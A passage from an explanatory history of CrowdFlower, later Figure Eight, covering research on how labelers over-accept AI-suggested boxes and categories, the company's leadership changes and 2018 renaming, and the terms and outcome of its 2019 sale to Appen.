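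The other half saw borders colored from blue (certain) to red (uncertain), much like the warnings in Figure Eight's patent. This group changed the uncertain boxes more often. The model's own boxes had an average overlap of 86.9% with carefully corrected labels, which people raised to 88.28% without colors and 88.98% with them. People with colors also took 24.8 seconds per image instead of 26.7, but the evidence for this time saving was weaker, as it was not statistically significant in a second analysis.

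The colors may also make some errors harder to find. People who saw them changed fewer of the blue boxes, which makes sense only if the model's confidence in those boxes is justified.

People accept suggested categories too. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), at least 11 people chose a category for each boxed object, usually after seeing a suggestion. People also categorized a small sample of the objects without suggestions. Suggesting a category raised its share of the answers by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO, an image collection, and by 7.0 points in another, Pascal VOC. It had no such effect in KITTI, a collection of street scenes, perhaps because cars are easier to recognize than kitchen utensils.

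These suggestions came from other people's earlier labels, so trust in AI is not the only cause of the bias. A statistical correction applied afterwards reduced the excess to 7.2 points for the kitchen objects and 3.2 points for Pascal VOC.

As with categories, adding contributors doesn't help if they all make the same error. If three contributors leave a misplaced box where the model put it, the merged box is misplaced too.

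Another possible remedy is to have people answer before they see the model's suggestion. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tried this with 51 high-school students, who each looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays. They deliberately used a mediocre model, which was 70% accurate according to the public labels. Of their 2,550 answers, the students changed 184 from wrong to right and 59 from right to wrong after seeing the model's.

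That apparent benefit depended on the labels used to score the answers. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees judged 23 of the 50 images too ambiguous to call. When the other 27 were scored by the panel's labels, the model's answers led to 61 corrections and 40 new mistakes. The model was trained on the same public collection that supplied the original labels, and much of its apparent help came from moving students toward those labels on the ambiguous images.

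Every student in the AI session answered first, so the experiment cannot show whether answering first reduced the bias. Answering first would also remove most of the time saving in labeling, because a person would have to draw each box before seeing the model's.

The extra effort of correcting a box instead of accepting it also seems to matter. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Some had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. This group rejected fewer figures and missed more errors, but its overall accuracy was no lower because it also rejected fewer correct figures.

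A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference. People who were skeptical of AI caught more of the errors. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. The task involved tables, but image labeling also requires people to understand rules, such as whether a person on a bicycle counts as a pedestrian.

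When the model misses an object, there is no suggestion for people to check. In the COCO images, Penquitt and colleagues found 16,219 missing boxes and only 254 wrong categories. They made searching a separate task, in which people were shown the objects already marked and added any others, over three rounds. With the new labels, the share of objects missed in COCO fell from 13.1% to 6.1%.

Figure Eight's test questions could have caught contributors who accepted a model's wrong suggestions, but only if the suggestions in those questions were often wrong. If a model's boxes are right 90% of the time, a contributor who accepts everything will score about 90% on randomly chosen test questions, far above the 60% cutoff in the breast cancer study. Test questions with deliberately misplaced boxes would expose such a contributor, and CrowdFlower had been planting errors in test questions since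 2011.

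## The new chief executive, the new name and the sale to Appen

The company released its image and video tools under a chief executive who was not a founder, and from April 2018 it released them under the name Figure Eight. Appen bought the company within another year.

### Hobbs, Biewald again, then Bordoli

Biewald had stepped aside as chief executive once before, in the summer of 2011, when he handed the job to Woody Hobbs after a six-month search. Hobbs had run several companies and sold one for more than $500 million. CrowdFlower was trying to win customers in finance and healthcare, where Biewald had no experience, and he told Mitra that he did not feel he was the best person for the job. He expected Hobbs to grow the company to 1,000 people.

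Hobbs was chief executive for less than a year. doc.surf's *Figure Eight Inc* cites a story dated 22 March 2012 headlined "CrowdFlower CO-Founder Lukas Biewald Becomes CEO (Again)". The company had about 107 people in 2019, still far from 1,000.

CrowdFlower next changed chief executives in the summer of 2016. Biewald was chief executive on 7 June, when the company announced a $10 million funding round. By 26 September, when it announced the Azure version of CrowdFlower AI, Robin Bordoli was chief executive and Biewald was chief data scientist. The company gave no reason in either announcement. Finovate's *CrowdFlower Rebrands as Figure Eight to Take Advantage of Booming Interest* states that Biewald led the company only until early 2015, but the company's own announcements from 2016 are better evidence.

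Bordoli had been a vice president and general manager at Marketo and Jive Software, according to Wellfound's *Figure Eight People*. Both companies sold business software by subscription, so he knew the kind of business CrowdFlower was becoming.

In November 2016, CrowdFlower named Biewald co-chairman of its scientific advisory board with Barney Pell, the founder of Powerset, where Biewald had worked (CrowdFlower, 2016). In 2017, Biewald and Van Pelt started another company, Weights & Biases, with Shawn Lewis. It makes tools for people who build machine learning models.

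### From running jobs to selling software

Bordoli wrote in a blog post, which Finovate quoted, that the company had moved from a managed service to "SaaS", or software as a service. Customers of software as a service pay a subscription and run their jobs themselves, whereas in a managed service the supplier's staff design and run each job for them.

He also listed a more obscure change, "abstracting sourcing human intelligence from the application of human intelligence", which means separating the supply of workers from the software that manages their work. A bank with confidential documents, for example, could write its instructions and test questions as usual but send the job to a contractor whose staff had signed nondisclosure agreements, instead of to the open crowd.

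CrowdFlower had always found its contributors through outside suppliers, starting with Mechanical Turk. The change seems to have been in how much say customers had in who did their work.

The best figures on the new model come from Appen (2019), the Australian data company that bought Figure Eight and had to justify the price to its shareholders. Figure Eight's revenue was about US$31 million in 2018, after growing by more than 50% a year since 2015. Its subscription revenue grew faster, by more than 70% a year and by more than 90% in 2018.

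By the end of 2018, customers had signed up for subscriptions worth about US$20 million a year. Even if they had paid at that rate all year, more than a third of the company's revenue would have come from other sources, so the company had only partly shifted to software.

About 200 customers paid for these subscriptions, at an average of roughly $100,000 each, compared with $280 for the tweet-sorting job of 2014. Biewald still spoke of "thousands of customers" in *$110 million startup CrowdFlower founder learned from Travis Kalanick* (2017), so most were presumably small or occasional buyers.

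In the same article he said that revenue had almost tripled that year. Appen's figures imply that revenue grew about three and a half times over the three years to 2018. If both are right, it grew little in 2016 and 2018 combined. He may have meant only one part of the business.

Subscriptions also had less effect on what customers bought than on how they paid. Appen told its shareholders that customers commonly raised their annual commitments as they used the platform more, so Figure Eight's income still depended on how much data its customers wanted labeled.

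### Investors and new staff

The company raised $58 million in all, more than half of it within about a year. Canvas Ventures, Trinity Ventures and Microsoft led the $10 million round of June 2016. Industry Ventures led a $20 million round on 12 June 2017, in which Salesforce's investment arm took part for the first time. Bordoli told investors and customers that machine learning was short of good training data and of people to step in when models failed. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI-augmented crowdsourcing company CrowdFlower raises $20M for enterprise push* (2017), he compared a model without them to a rocket with a large engine but no fuel or navigation system.

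CrowdFlower planned to spend the new money on data scientists, engineers and salespeople. Its most important hire was Robert Munro, whom it recruited from Amazon a month later as vice president of machine learning. At Amazon he had led development of the cloud division's first services for analyzing text.

Munro had already been a CrowdFlower customer. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, he managed 2,000 members of the Haitian diaspora who used CrowdFlower's software to translate emergency messages, sort them and work out where they came from. Relief workers needed this information immediately, and Munro (2017) recalled on his blog that the whole system was running within 48 hours. He later used the same data in his doctoral research on how AI could identify urgent messages.

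When the company changed its name in April 2018, it promoted Munro to chief technology officer. It also hired Alyssa Simpson Rochwerger from IBM Watson to run its products and added Louis Monier, founder of the early search engine AltaVista, to its board.

### Why "Figure Eight"

Figure Eight (2018) announced the new name on 3 April 2018, though some accounts date the change to March. Bordoli had previewed the name in his blog post, which may explain the difference if he published the post a few days earlier.

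The company chose the name with "one of the top naming agencies in the valley", and Bordoli offered several reasons for it:

- A figure eight is a continuous loop.
- A byte, a basic unit of computer data, has eight bits.
- Carbon has atomic number 6 and silicon has atomic number 14, a difference of eight. Carbon is essential to human bodies and silicon to computers, so Bordoli called the number a bridge between humans and machines.

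Only the loop explanation relates to how the product worked. The carbon and silicon explanation sounds like something a person would notice after choosing the name.

The company also said it wanted a name for a platform that combined machine learning with human intelligence, "rather than just using human intelligence to label data". It had already been moving toward this description. In September 2016 CrowdFlower told the press that it helped data teams "collect, clean, and label their data at scale". By July 2017 it was advertising a platform that "trains, tests, and tunes machine learning models", and it kept that wording when it became Figure Eight.

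### Did it do more than label data?

The company had some grounds for the claim. It had set up a machine learning team in 2017 and then added specialists in computer vision, language and the design of software for people. According to Munro, some Figure Eight customers wanted help with everything from training data to a working model, while others wanted only advice on labeling their data.

But Figure Eight described the team's new products as a way to improve "the accuracy and throughput of the annotation process", meaning labeling. Much of the new machine learning was meant to help people label faster. Building models for individual customers was also closer to consulting, a word Bordoli himself had used in 2017, than to software that customers ran on their own. This work conflicted with his plan to move away from managed services.

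Appen's list of Figure Eight's products, published 11 months after the renaming, has four entries: an interface for running labeling jobs, a set of labeling tools, software to automate labeling, and private installations for customers with sensitive data. None is a product like CrowdFlower AI. Figure Eight may still have offered one, but Appen did not think it worth mentioning to the shareholders who were paying for the purchase.

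People still did much of the work. Contributors delivered 325 million judgments in 2018 (Appen, 2019), or almost 900,000 a day.

The number weakens the company's claim less than it seems to. In the same press release, Figure Eight reported a total of more than 10 billion judgments since it began. Spread evenly over 11 years, that would be about 900 million a year, nearly three times the figure for 2018. If the two numbers count the same thing, people were supplying far fewer judgments than before while revenue more than tripled.

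Models may have taken over some of the easy work, and customers may have been ordering slower work, such as image labeling. Revenue in 2018 came to almost 10 cents per judgment, compared with about one cent per tweet in the 2014 job, where each tweet probably got more than one judgment. Both explanations fit these figures, as does the simpler one that the company counted judgments differently in the two totals.

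Biewald's account of the company's history makes the renaming look less like a change of direction. He told Moehring in 2022 that he had wanted to solve a shortage of training data that was holding machine learning back when he started. He had said much the same in the 2017 article. Travis Kalanick, who later cofounded Uber, was one of his first mentors. He found the startup's phone number on its website, invested about $50,000 and drove Biewald to meetings with investors. He also told Biewald to take "machine learning" out of his pitch because investors "wouldn't understand it".

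Biewald's account is fairly believable because his earlier work on search at Yahoo and Powerset depended on labeled data. However, founders often remember their early plans as being close to what later succeeded, and by 2017 machine learning was very fashionable. In 2011 he had described his business to Mitra as "enterprise crowdsourcing", though he would also have said that if he was following Kalanick's advice. If his account is right, CrowdFlower started with machine learning as its purpose, sold general crowd work because customers would pay for it, and put machine learning back into its pitch once investors were interested.

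In July 2018 Figure Eight became a partner for AutoML, a Google cloud service that trains a model on a customer's labeled examples. Google supplied the model, and Figure Eight labeled data for customers who had too few examples. By 2019 it had similar arrangements with Amazon, IBM and Microsoft. These partnerships were probably sensible for a company of about 100 people, since the cloud companies could spend far more on models, but they limited Figure Eight's role to labeling.

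### What Appen paid

Appen announced the purchase on 11 March 2019. It wanted the software, the subscription income and a wider range of customers. It had little need for another crowd of workers because it already had more than a million contractors, who worked in over 180 languages.

Appen would pay US$175 million upfront, or 5.7 times Figure Eight's 2018 revenue. Investors had valued the company at $110 million in 2017. Appen would also pay an earn-out, an extra sum of up to US$125 million that depended on how much subscription revenue grew in 2019. People often describe the deal as a $300 million sale, as Moehring did when she introduced Biewald, because they include the maximum earn-out. Appen expected to pay an earn-out of US$60–80 million, which meant roughly US$12–15 million of additional revenue at the multiples it gave.

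Growth fell well short of this. Figure Eight had a weak second quarter, and at the end of 2019 its subscriptions were worth about US$25 million a year, up 25% from a year earlier. They had grown by more than 65% a year over the previous three years. Appen's *High performance underpinned by strong organic growth* (2020) nevertheless reported that Figure Eight had rebounded to "high growth", and cited average growth of 56% a year since 2015, most of which came before Appen owned the company.

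Appen settled the earn-out in 2020 for A$39.04 million, according to its annual report for that year. This was about US$24 million at the time, judging by the size of the loan Appen took out for the payment.

| US$ million | Maximum | Appen's forecast | Paid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Upfront | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| Earn-out | 125 | 60–80 | about 24 |
| Total | 300 | 235–255 | about 199 |

The total is approximate because the upfront sum was subject to small adjustments when the sale closed. It is still about a third less than the $300 million usually cited.

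Figure Eight was also losing money. Appen's underlying earnings for 2019, before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, were A$107.3 million without Figure Eight and A$101.0 million with it. The difference implies a loss of about A$6 million in the nine months after the purchase. Appen had expected a loss at first, and had forecast that Figure Eight would become profitable by the second half of 2020.

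When a company buys another, its accountants have to divide the price among the things it bought. Appen recorded these intangible assets for Figure Eight:

| Asset | A$ million |
|---|---:|
| Software platform | 70.5 |
| Customer relationships | 7.7 |
| Brand | 0.9 |
| Goodwill | 203.5 |

Goodwill is the part of the price that accountants cannot assign to a particular asset. Here it includes the skills of the staff and Appen's hopes for the combined business. The software was by far the most valuable identifiable asset, worth about 80 times as much as the year-old name. The name's value was low partly because Appen did not plan to keep it.

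### The platform under Appen

Appen completed the purchase on 2 April 2019. When it announced this, Appen said Figure Eight's customers could already send work to Appen's crowd directly through the Figure Eight platform. This is good evidence for Bordoli's claim that he had separated the workers from the software, because connecting another crowd would probably have taken much longer if the platform had depended on a particular one.

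For the rest of 2019, Figure Eight ran largely as an independent division. Appen then merged it into the main business and stopped reporting its revenue separately in the 2020 accounts. Over two years, Appen wrote off the value of the brand name Bordoli had chosen. The 2020 accounts still reflected his distinction, dividing most of Appen's revenue into platform subscriptions and the supply of a crowd.

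The purchase did little to reduce Appen's dependence on a few very large customers, one of Appen's stated aims. Its five biggest customers provided 88.2% of revenue in 2019 and 88.9% in 2020. Figure Eight's roughly 200 customers were too small to make much difference to a company with sales of about A$600 million.

As of late 2026, Appen is still listed on the Australian stock exchange. It calls its labeling platform the AI Data Platform (ADAP) and advertises it in *AI Training Data & Human Data for AI Models* with the phrase "automation meets human oversight". The platform appears to have developed from Figure Eight's, since Appen's help pages still explain the trust-weighted score that CrowdFlower called "confidence".

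Appen's work has changed more than its sales pitch. It now sells records of AI agents carrying out tasks, data for training robots, and tests of whether language models make things up. It also emphasizes experts more than the size of its crowd. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, its Chinese business, 澳鹏 (2026), promoted a platform for experts and collections of especially difficult examples. People who want to label data for Appen now sign up on a site called CrowdGen.
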